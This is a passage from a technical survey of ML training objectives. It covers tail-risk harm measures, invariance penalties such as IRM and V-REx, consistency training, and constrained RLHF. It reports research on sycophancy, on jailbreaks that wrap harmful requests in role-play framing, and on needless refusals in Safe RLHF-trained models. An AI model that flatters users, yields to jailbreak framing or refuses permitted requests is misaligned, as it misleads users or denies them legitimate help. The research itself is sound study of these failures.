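Suppose one model causes 1 unit of harm in 1% of its outputs, and another causes 10,000 units in one output out of a million. Both have an expected harm of 0.01, so the harm term is the same for both. But training will probably affect them differently, because a batch of 1,000 outputs from the second model has only a 0.1% chance of containing a disaster. In almost every batch its measured harm is zero, so the penalty does not change the model.

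A limit on the average cost can also allow a very harmful reply if enough other replies are harmless. Du and colleagues first require every possible reply to have a cost of at most zero, but say this is hard to achieve with neural networks. Like most earlier work, they then limit only the average cost. That limit allows one reply with a cost of 99 if 99 others each have a cost of −1.

A tail-risk measure depends only on the worst outcomes. The most common one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average harm over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

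| Share of outputs counted | Frequent small harm | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All (expected harm) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

Replacing the average with CVaR makes the second model look worse, but only if α is below 1%. A smaller α also leaves less data to learn from. With α = 0.1%, only one output in a batch of 1,000 counts towards the measure, and the batch will usually not include the disaster. Developers would have to search for dangerous outputs, for example with prompts written to provoke them, and then correct for how rare such prompts are in normal use.

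Averages also don't show who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. Expected harm is the same for both, and so is CVaR if everyone who is harmed is harmed equally.

One proposal is to weight each person's probability of harm before adding them up. Heidari and colleagues, in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021), use weights that match how people tend to perceive risk, overstating small probabilities and understating large ones. If people perceive a risk of one in a thousand as one in a hundred, a policy that exposes 1,000 people to it counts as harming ten people, while a policy that is certain to harm one person counts as harming one. Beckers and colleagues caution that people sometimes treat very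 small probabilities as zero instead, in which case the weighting would leave rare disasters out of the total.

All of these measures need harm scores that distinguish a disaster from an ordinary failure. OpenAI's safety score stops at 0, so a catastrophic reply gets the same reward as any other definite violation. In a cost model fitted to comparisons, the gap between the nerve agent and the insult was the same as the gap between the insult and the greeting. If the second model's disaster scored 5 on such a scale instead of 10,000, its CVaR at 0.1% would be 0.005, making it look far safer than the model that often causes small harms.

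## Penalising reliance on patterns that do not carry over

Technicians often put marks on X-rays, and the way they do this differs between hospitals. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use these marks as an example of a pattern that a diagnostic model should not learn. A mark can be associated with illness in one hospital and unrelated to it in another, like the make of scanner that forecaster B relied on.

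Suppose half of all patients are ill. The mark matches the diagnosis for 80% of patients in the first hospital and 90% in the second, while the visible signs in the lung match it for 75% of patients in both. On the combined data, a model that uses only the mark is right 85% of the time and a model that uses only the lung is right 75% of the time, so ordinary training favours the mark. In a third hospital, the mark matches the diagnosis for only 10% of patients, so the first model's accuracy drops to 10% while the second model's stays at 75%.

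This fault is not visible in the combined data. The mark reader is right 85% of the time overall, so if it states 85% confidence in every diagnosis, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The fault appears only when someone compares the two hospitals and finds that the mark reader is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) divides a model into a part that turns inputs into features and a classifier that turns features into answers. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. The lung passes this test because the best confidence to place in it is 75% in both hospitals, but the mark fails because the best confidence is 80% in one hospital and 90% in the other.

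Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore replaces the classifier with a single number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's raw score f:

L = Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the prediction loss in environment e. The derivative measures how quickly that loss would change if all the model's scores were scaled up slightly. If it is not zero, scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment, so w = 1 is not the best choice there.

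For cross-entropy with two classes, the derivative is the average of f · (p − y), where f is the raw score, p the stated probability and y the outcome. The mark reader's 85% corresponds to a raw score of 1.73. Its derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first hospital and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the second, and the squares add up to 0.015. The lung reader's derivative is zero in both hospitals. The prediction loss summed over the hospitals is 0.85 for the mark reader and 1.12 for the lung reader, so the lung reader has the lower total only if λ is above about 19.

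### Penalising the variance of risk

V-REx compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise the variance of the prediction loss, or risk, between environments:

L = average of Rₑ + λ · variance of Rₑ

| Model | Risk, hospital 1 | Risk, hospital 2 | Average | Variance | L at λ = 2 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
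| S | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| T | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

T has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds 4, although its average loss is 0.04 higher. Krueger and colleagues add the variance to the sum of the risks instead of their average, which raises the threshold to 8. The same value of λ may therefore weight the penalty differently in different papers.

T has a much higher loss than S in the first hospital. The case for choosing T is that the change from the first hospital to the second may occur again between the second and a third. S's risk would then rise by another 0.20, to 0.50, while T's would stay at 0.24.

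Equal risks are a sensible aim only if the environments are equally hard. Suppose the second hospital has a blurry scanner, and no model can get its risk there below 0.30. V-REx can then reduce the variance only by making predictions worse in the first hospital. IRM avoids this problem because a model that is suitably less confident about blurred images has a derivative of zero in both hospitals, even though its risks differ. V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of cases also changes between environments. In one set of tests with very unequal mixes, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 combinations of settings for each mix. IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did in 2% to 24% of trials.

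The standard test for both methods is Colored MNIST, which has the same structure as the X-ray example. The model must classify handwritten digits as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The digit's colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%.

| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with colours reversed |
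|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Lowest loss in the worst environment | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Prediction loss alone, grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Both penalties removed most of the reliance on colour. However, for some of the results in this table, researchers had tuned the settings on the test images, which nobody could do for a hospital whose images they don't yet have.

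### One term for calibration and invariance

In the IRMv1 derivative, p − y averages to zero at every score if the model is calibrated in that environment. Wald and colleagues prove a connection between calibration and invariance. They call a classifier invariant if, at each output, the outcome has the same observed frequency in every environment. A classifier that is calibrated in every training environment is invariant. Conversely, remapping an invariant classifier's outputs can calibrate it in every training environment without raising its squared error in any of them. One penalty can therefore serve as both L_cal and L_inv, with a single weight.

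Their penalty, CLOvE, calculates the Maximum Mean Calibration Error (MMCE) separately in each environment and adds up the results. This is stricter than IRMv1, which sets only one condition per environment, so that overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM selects a predictor that does worse in new environments. In a version with two binary features, the model with the lowest loss among those with zero IRMv1 penalty still uses the unreliable feature. Wald and colleagues show that CLOvE finds the right model there. A constant forecast like forecaster A's also has zero CLOvE penalty, so the prediction loss is needed to rule it out.

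Calibration in the training hospitals does not by itself guarantee anything about a new hospital. Wald and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear classifiers, but only under strong assumptions. The features must be normally distributed within each diagnosis, the stable ones must relate to the illness in the same way in every hospital, and the data must be unlimited. With d unreliable features, the classifier must also be calibrated in more than 2d hospitals that differ in sufficiently varied ways, so one unreliable feature requires at least three hospitals and a hundred require at least 201. They regard the theory more as motivation for the method than as a full justification.

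They tested CLOvE on WILDS, a collection of datasets that differ between real places or groups, by fine-tuning the top layers of models that others had designed. For tumour detection in tissue slides from an unseen hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. For classifying land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. The tumour result is less certain, because accuracy before fine-tuning varied between the four runs with a standard deviation of 14 points. Correcting the finished models' outputs without retraining gave about half of the gain on tumours and 40% of the gain on satellite images.

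### Consistency training for language models

A language model has a similar fault when its answer depends on something in the prompt that should not matter. Many models agree with an opinion the user has mentioned, which researchers call sycophancy. Others refuse a harmful request but comply when the user presents it as part of a story or role-play, which is a form of jailbreak. Developers can find such patterns without data from several sources, because they can write both versions of a prompt themselves.

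Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, first have the model answer a clean question. They then add a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and train the model to give its own clean answer to the altered question:

L = −log P(clean answer | altered question)

Nobody has to know the right answer. The suggested option is chosen at random and is sometimes correct, so the model learns to ignore the suggestion instead of contradicting it.

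The table gives results for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. Each number is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the number is how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training on clean questions.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
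|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly answered example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced the effect of most others, by 37% on average. It barely changed the effect of option order, possibly because that cue adds no text for the model to learn to ignore.

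Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, and four smaller models. They compared it with a penalty on the network's internal activity:

L = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers that the network passes from one layer to the next, and h₀ is the same list in the model before training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In a preliminary test on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, copying the clean prompt's activity into the network while it read the wrapped prompt made the model resist the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with the penalty achieved 64%.

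Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, and training on the clean answers did not lower the models' accuracy on exam questions. The two methods differed on jailbreaks. Training on the clean answers cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. The next table gives one average over ClearHarm and a second set of attacks, and another over two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

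| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Same internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Same answer | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

A model that refuses every request is perfectly consistent, so a consistency term alone cannot prevent needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would solve this, but they did not test it. Their two sets of harmless requests contained only 191 prompts in total, all chosen to look harmful, so the 75.5% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

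Consistency training can also spread bad behaviour, since a model that answers a plain harmful request would learn to answer the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on jailbreaks where the model had refused the plain request.

### Too few environments

Unlike a language model's developers, a hospital usually cannot choose its environments. The proofs for invariance penalties require many environments, even under favourable assumptions. For linear models, Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks across environments identify the true causes of the outcome if the environments include three different interventions on every input. A model with ten inputs would need 30 interventions to meet this condition, and a model that reads X-rays has thousands of pixels as inputs.

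*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows how a model can keep the penalty small without being invariant. The paper constructs a predictor that ignores the unreliable features for inputs close to the training data and uses them for all other inputs. The penalty stays small because the predictor uses these features on hardly any training examples. In a hospital whose data differ enough from the training hospitals' data, it would use them for most patients.

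The environments must also differ in how common the misleading pattern is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests on text, including one by Dranker and colleagues (2021) on whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of writing, but it did better when Dranker and colleagues built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. But developers who know a bias that well can often remove it directly, for instance by cropping the marks off the X-rays.

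### Benchmarks on which plain training does as well

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of tests for comparing methods under the same conditions, and found that none of the methods reliably beat training on the prediction loss alone. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on four of DomainBed's datasets, three of which contain photographs and drawings from different sources. They chose V-REx's settings using data from the training environments.

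| Dataset | Prediction loss alone | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

The penalties no longer have an advantage, even on Colored MNIST. A model that uses colour is more accurate in the training environments than one that uses shape, so choosing λ by accuracy in those environments will give a value too small to work.

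Wald and colleagues suggest a different rule, which is to choose the model with the lowest average ECE across the training environments from among those with acceptable accuracy there. They trained 300 models on Colored MNIST by three methods. The correlation between this average ECE and accuracy on reversed colours was −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. The rule looks promising, but Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset with a single, very strong shortcut.

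### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Invariance penalties, like calibration penalties, have almost no effect once a large network has memorised its training data. The risk is then close to zero in every training environment, so its variance across environments, CLOvE and the IRMv1 derivative are all close to zero too, even if the network relies on the marks on its X-rays.

A cleverer penalty might not help. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that in some settings every method that fits the training data perfectly must fail. Each example in their setting is a long list of numbers made up of a core signal, a spurious signal and random noise. The core signal has the same relation to the label in every environment, while the spurious signal is multiplied by a number θ between −1 and 1 that depends on the environment. There are two training environments,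 and each list contains more numbers than there are training examples.

The theorem concerns linear classifiers that classify every training example correctly with some margin, however small. With a probability of at least 99%, any such classifier that a method learns from the data has an error of at least 50% in the worst environment, which is no better than guessing. A classifier that uses only the core signal also fits all the training data and can have an arbitrarily low error, but the data contain too little information to distinguish it from the others that fit.

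The proof uses the fact that, in so many dimensions, only the part of the classifier that is a weighted sum of the training examples noticeably affects its predictions. For the classifier to reach the required margin, that sum must give enough weight to the examples from the first environment, and each of them also adds its spurious signal. Let ρ be the classifier's reliance on the spurious signal divided by its reliance on the core signal. The signal it detects in environment θ is proportional to 1 + θρ. If ρ is at least 1, this is zero at θ = −1/ρ, where the classifier can only guess.

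The theorem shows that such settings exist for any pair of training sets with more than 65 examples each, not that every dataset is like this. It also covers only linear models, although Wald and colleagues argue that a method that fails in such a simple case is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. In their simulations, with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRM, V-REx and three other methods beat plain training while the lists were short. As the lists grew and the models began to fit every example, the results of all five methods fell back towards those of plain training.

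### Training in two stages

Wald and colleagues also propose a solution, which is to apply the invariance condition where the model cannot memorise the data. They first train a separate classifier for each of the two environments on half of the data, letting both fit perfectly. They then combine the classifiers' scores, using the other half of the data to choose a multiplier for each, subject to the condition that the result treats the two environments alike. This second step cannot memorise the data because it sets only two numbers.

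Suppose the mark's strength is 1 in the first hospital and 0.5 in the second. Leaving out noise, the two classifiers are

first = lung + 1 · mark

second = lung + 0.5 · mark

Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves 0.5 · lung and no mark. If the mark had the same strength in both hospitals, cancelling it would cancel the lung as well, so this method also depends on environments that differ. Wald and colleagues prove that it reaches a low error in every environment when the environments differ enough and the signals are strong enough.

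Wald and colleagues tested their two-stage method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. They wanted the model to miss water birds equally often on both backgrounds. Penalising the difference between the two miss rates worked for an ordinary linear model only until it had about 1,000 features, enough to fit all the training data. With two stages, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, whatever the number of features. This is a modest gain on one artificial dataset, and they leave a thorough test to others.

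The theorem is less of a concern for consistency training. When developers know in advance which features should not affect the prediction, they can build that knowledge into the data by pairing each input with a copy in which those features are changed. Wald and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis and note that the methods have worked in large models.

### Recent tests on text

Grunenwald and colleagues report the most favourable recent results for IRM. They classified book reviews by helpfulness, news articles by topic and film descriptions by genre. Shortcuts came from words inserted to match the label, a hidden common cause, or a biased selection of examples. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other and was reversed in the test data. IRM beat plain training on the test data in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage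 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

The experiment avoids the problem of perfect fit. The language model, DistilBERT, stayed frozen, and training adjusted only a final layer with 768 weights per output, using at least 70,000 examples. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently when the whole network is trained, as it usually is in practice.

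They also tested a natural shortcut, the link between gender and profession in 397,000 online biographies. For each of ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, they selected training environments in which gender matched the stereotype 99% and 80% of the time, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Average accuracy was 43.4% with plain training and 78.8% with IRM. The gains were larger for pairs of similar professions, where the rest of the text does less to distinguish them. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

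The results were weaker when the shortcut already had a meaning in the language model. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. With plain training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. IRM reduced this drop to 14.6 points at λ = 10 and 4.9 points at λ = 100. But overall test accuracy rose only slightly at λ = 10, from 73.9% with plain training to 74.5%, and fell to 70.4% at λ = 100.

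A complete reversal of the shortcut is also the test most favourable to IRM. If most future cases resemble the training data and only some come from the reversed setting, IRM gives the higher overall accuracy only when the reversed share is large enough. Calculated from the accuracies in the nine comparisons, the required share ranges from 4% for film descriptions with inserted words to 36% for news articles with biased selection.

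## Fixed weights or explicit limits

Researchers who add terms to a prediction loss must choose a weight for each one. Trying five values for each of three weights takes 125 training runs. Tuning one weight at a time takes fewer, but the best value of each usually depends on the other two. Many researchers therefore fix the weights and give little reason. *CURVE* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict collisions from driving video and adds three terms to its prediction loss. The term that penalises the model for being more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers has a weight of 1.0, and the other two have weights of 0.01 and 0.001. The paper's only explanation is that these settings follow standard practice.

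### Scaling, schedules and learned weights

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its term. If a developer rescales a cost model's harm scores from 0–1 to 0–100, the same λ penalises harm a hundred times as much. One remedy is to divide each term by its size at the start of training. This removes the arbitrary units, but it also removes real differences in size, so a model that starts out nearly harmless gets the same pressure to reduce harm as one that starts out dangerous.

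Some researchers change the weight during training. With IRM, for example, they often start with a small λ and raise it later, so that the network learns useful features before the penalty restricts it. This can help, but it requires choosing three numbers instead of one: the initial weight, the final weight and the time of the change.

Training can't learn λ just by minimising the combined objective, because the sum is smallest when λ is zero. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed a way round this in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses* (2018). They give each term Lᵢ its own adjustable number σᵢ and minimise the sum of

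Lᵢ / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ

The logarithm stops σᵢ from growing without limit. For a given Lᵢ, the expression is lowest when σᵢ² = Lᵢ, so the weight on that term becomes 1/(2Lᵢ). A term of 0.1 gets a weight of 5, and a term of 0.01 gets a weight of 50. The learned weights even out the sizes of the terms and don't reflect anyone's judgement of how much harm matters.

### Editing conflicting gradients

Other methods leave the weights alone and change the gradients. The best known, usually called gradient surgery, checks whether the gradients of two terms conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative. If so, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

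g₁ becomes g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Suppose a model has two parameters. The prediction loss has gradient (2, 0) and the harm term has gradient (−1, 1), so their plain sum is (1, 1). A small step against this sum lowers the prediction loss but leaves harm unchanged, because (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have a dot product of zero. The edited gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a small step against their sum, (1, 2), lowers both terms.

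If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, gradient surgery reduces both to zero and training stops. This happens wherever neither term can fall without the other rising. Many models satisfy this condition, from accurate and harmful ones to inaccurate and harmless ones, and which one training reaches depends largely on the starting point. Gradient surgery can avoid wasteful conflicts during training, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for less harm.

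The evidence that more complicated methods beat a well-tuned weighted sum is weak. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin and colleagues (2022) found that simply adding the losses did as well as these methods when the networks had standard regularisation. Xin and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about tuned weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* Both groups studied networks that learn several tasks at once, so their results are only indirect evidence about calibration and harm penalties.

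### A model that no weight selects

Suppose a developer has three finished models, unrelated to the three forecasters discussed earlier, and has to choose one.

| Model | Prediction loss | Harm | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1.25 | Sum, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.290 | 0.335 | 0.380 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.310 | 0.325 | 0.340 |

B has a lower sum than A only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below 1, so no value of λ selects B. Requiring harm to be at most 0.06 does select B, because this limit excludes A, and B has a lower prediction loss than C.

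Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a continuous version of this problem in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = 0.52, where cos x is 0.87. Minimising cos x + λ sin x doesn't give this answer for any λ. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is well below the limit but the loss is as high as possible. At λ = 1, both endpoints are minima.

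The advantage of the limit disappears if the developer may choose at random. Using A for half of all cases and C for the other half gives an average prediction loss of 0.25 and an average harm of 0.06, which is slightly better than B. In the example with cosines, switching between the two ends gives an average loss of 0.5 instead of 0.87. A hospital might still refuse to mix A and C, since patients assigned to A would face five times the expected harm of patients assigned to C.

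Language models sample their replies at random, so one model can behave like A on some replies and like C on others. If training could give every reply any probability, it could reach every such mixture, and some λ would make the best policy within the limit also a best policy for the weighted sum. Real networks only approximate this, but the objection that fixed weights can't reach some models is still weaker for a language model than for a single classifier.

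### The case for stating a limit

The other two arguments that Ramirez and colleagues make don't depend on the shape of the trade-off. One is that tuning a penalty weight takes several training runs. They consider a network that must work with only half of its parameters. They started with one weight that left 25% of the parameters and another that left 85%, and a search by repeated halving needed five more runs to get close enough to 50%. A method that took the 50% limit as its input could reach that limit in one run.

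Finally, Ramirez and colleagues argue that explicit limits make developers more accountable. People outside the company can debate and check a limit such as "at most 1% of replies may give dangerous instructions", and anyone who relaxes it to 2% has to change the number in public. Lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.7 may have the same effect on the replies, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues say that a developer who wants no unsafe replies may therefore end up accepting a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, without ever stating that trade.

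This argument is good when the limit applies to something people can count, but weaker when it applies to a cost model's score, whose units mean little to anyone outside the project. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that penalties suit goals without a clear threshold. Calibration is probably one of these goals in many applications, since an ECE of 0.03 is better than 0.04 but nothing in particular happens at 0.035.

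### How a multiplier works

The simplest way to train with a limit is to let the weight adjust itself. Such a weight is called a multiplier, and it usually starts at zero. At each step, training

1. measures the harm and subtracts the limit,
2. multiplies the difference by a step size η and adds the result to λ, replacing any negative total with zero,
3. updates the model to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the harm.

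The rule for λ is therefore

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (harm − limit))

A fixed weight is the special case η = 0.

Suppose a model with harm h has prediction loss (1 − h)², so reducing harm below 1 worsens its predictions, and the limit on harm is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, we train the model fully at the current λ in each round, which gives h = 1 − λ/2. With η = 1, the first rounds are as follows.

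| Round | λ | Harm | Harm above the limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The multiplier approaches 0.8 and harm approaches 0.6. The final multiplier is the rate at which the prediction loss falls as the limit rises, so raising the limit by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.008.

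Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with multipliers on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, both as fixed weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. As fixed weights, the 14 smallest values gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The multiplier reached 70% with 15 of the step sizes and was too slow with the other five. Its accuracy at 70% was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that met the limit by the smallest margin.

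They point out that a finer search between two of the fixed weights might have found one that worked. The task is also tiny, and each run takes about five seconds. But the experiment shows why a step size is easier to choose than a weight. A poor step size makes training slow or unstable, whereas a poor weight gives a finished model with the wrong amount of harm. The multiplier added about 5% to each run's time here and less than 2% in the experiment with half the parameters.

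### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. They trained separate reward and cost models on human comparisons, then used PPO to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero, with a multiplier in place of a fixed weight. To make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless replies, they added terms to the cost model's training that raised the scores of harmful replies and lowered those of harmless ones. They applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and human judges found the result more helpful and less harmful.

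Later results were less consistent. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained three newer models with Safe RLHF and four other methods, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF ranked second of the five methods for both helpfulness (5.9) and harmlessness (8.4). On Mistral-7B, it scored about the same for harmlessness (8.5) but only 3.4 for helpfulness, while the other methods scored between 4.7 and 5.0. Liang, Hsu and colleagues attribute the low score to excessive caution, but they were comparing Safe RLHF with a rival method of their own, and Mistral may have needed different settings.

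A working limit should not produce this much caution, because the multiplier falls once the model meets the limit. Yet the average cost on the test prompts was −1.7 for Mistral and below −5 for both Llama models, far under Safe RLHF's usual limit of zero. The multiplier may have stayed high for too long, or refusing may have been the easiest way to get under the limit.

The rival method lets users choose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. Liang, Hsu and colleagues train separate models to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. They subtract the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's, and the harmful model's from the harmless model's, then add both differences to a base model. Each difference has its own weight, which a user can change in seconds without retraining.

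### High-confidence limits

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets the limit, since a low average cost on a sample of replies may be luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by splitting the prompts into two sets. They train on the first set with a deliberately strict limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then test the finished model on the second set and calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

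upper bound = average cost + t · (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of replies tested, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on the chosen confidence. If the bound is above zero, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.05, with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 test replies and 95% confidence, t is 1.65 and the bound is +0.002, so the model fails. With 2,000 replies and the same average, the bound is −0.013, so the model passes.

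Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of their method returning a model that breaks the limit is no higher than the user allows. They applied it to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve on earlier methods in helpfulness and harmlessness.

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score on prompts like the ones tested, but not errors in the cost model itself, which could be serious here. Chittepu and colleagues leave out Safe RLHF's extra terms and train the cost model on comparisons alone, so the bound applies to a score whose zero point is arbitrary.

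### A fixed penalty for breaking the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change the cost model instead. They object that a comparison must mark one reply as more harmful even when both are harmless. Because five replies give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one of their examples, a reply tells a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. Safe RLHF's cost model classified the reply as unsafe, while their own, which learns only from safe and unsafe labels, classified it as safe.

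They also drop the multiplier and maximise

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − limit)

with a fixed λ. Since the penalty applies only above the limit, this objective can find solutions that an ordinary weighted sum misses. In the example with three models and a limit of 0.06, the corresponding sums are 0.20 + 0.04λ for A, 0.26 for B and 0.30 for C, so any λ above 1.5 selects B. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism, because the limit is still part of the objective.

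Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the reason is simple. Exceeding the limit by more than ε would cost more than R_max, and no gain in reward could make up for that. (They state the theorem for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the possible gain is then twice as large, so λ would have to be at least 2R_max/ε.)

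With a maximum reward of 10 and an ε of 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000 even in the simple case. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. They tested several values and report that a reasonable λ kept safety high. Human judges preferred their model to existing methods about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

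### Limits in preference training

Safe RLHF trains three models: a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du and colleagues train only two. They first train a language model on the helpfulness comparisons with DPO. The increase in a reply's probability under this model, relative to the starting model, indicates how helpful the reply is, so this model also serves as the reward model.

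They then train a second language model on the harmlessness comparisons. For a pair of replies, let Δ be β times the change in the log-probability of the more harmful reply, minus the same quantity for the less harmful one. The loss for the second model is

−log σ((Δ of the helpful model − Δ of the new model) / λ)

At the best fit, the new model's Δ equals the helpful model's Δ minus λ times the difference in cost. If two replies are equally helpful but the first has a cost 1 unit higher, and λ is 2, the new model's Δ is −2. After each round, the multiplier λ changes and the new model trains again. On a safety dataset and a test of truthfulness, Du and colleagues report that their method balances helpfulness and harmlessness better than most earlier methods and about as well as the best of them.

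### Objections to limits

Multipliers can oscillate. In the example with a limit of 0.6, a step size of 4 raises λ from 0 to 1.6 after the first round. Harm then drops to 0.2, so the next update returns λ to 0 and harm to 1. This cycle repeats forever, and its average harm is exactly 0.6, although no single version of the model is near the limit. Smaller steps solve the problem here, but not always. Ramirez and colleagues note that the plain update does not converge at all on the problem with cosines. The update worked at all eight limits they tested only after they added damping, which makes λ respond to changes in the violation as well as its size. Damping adds settings to tune, and noise from estimating harm on small batches keeps the multiplier moving.

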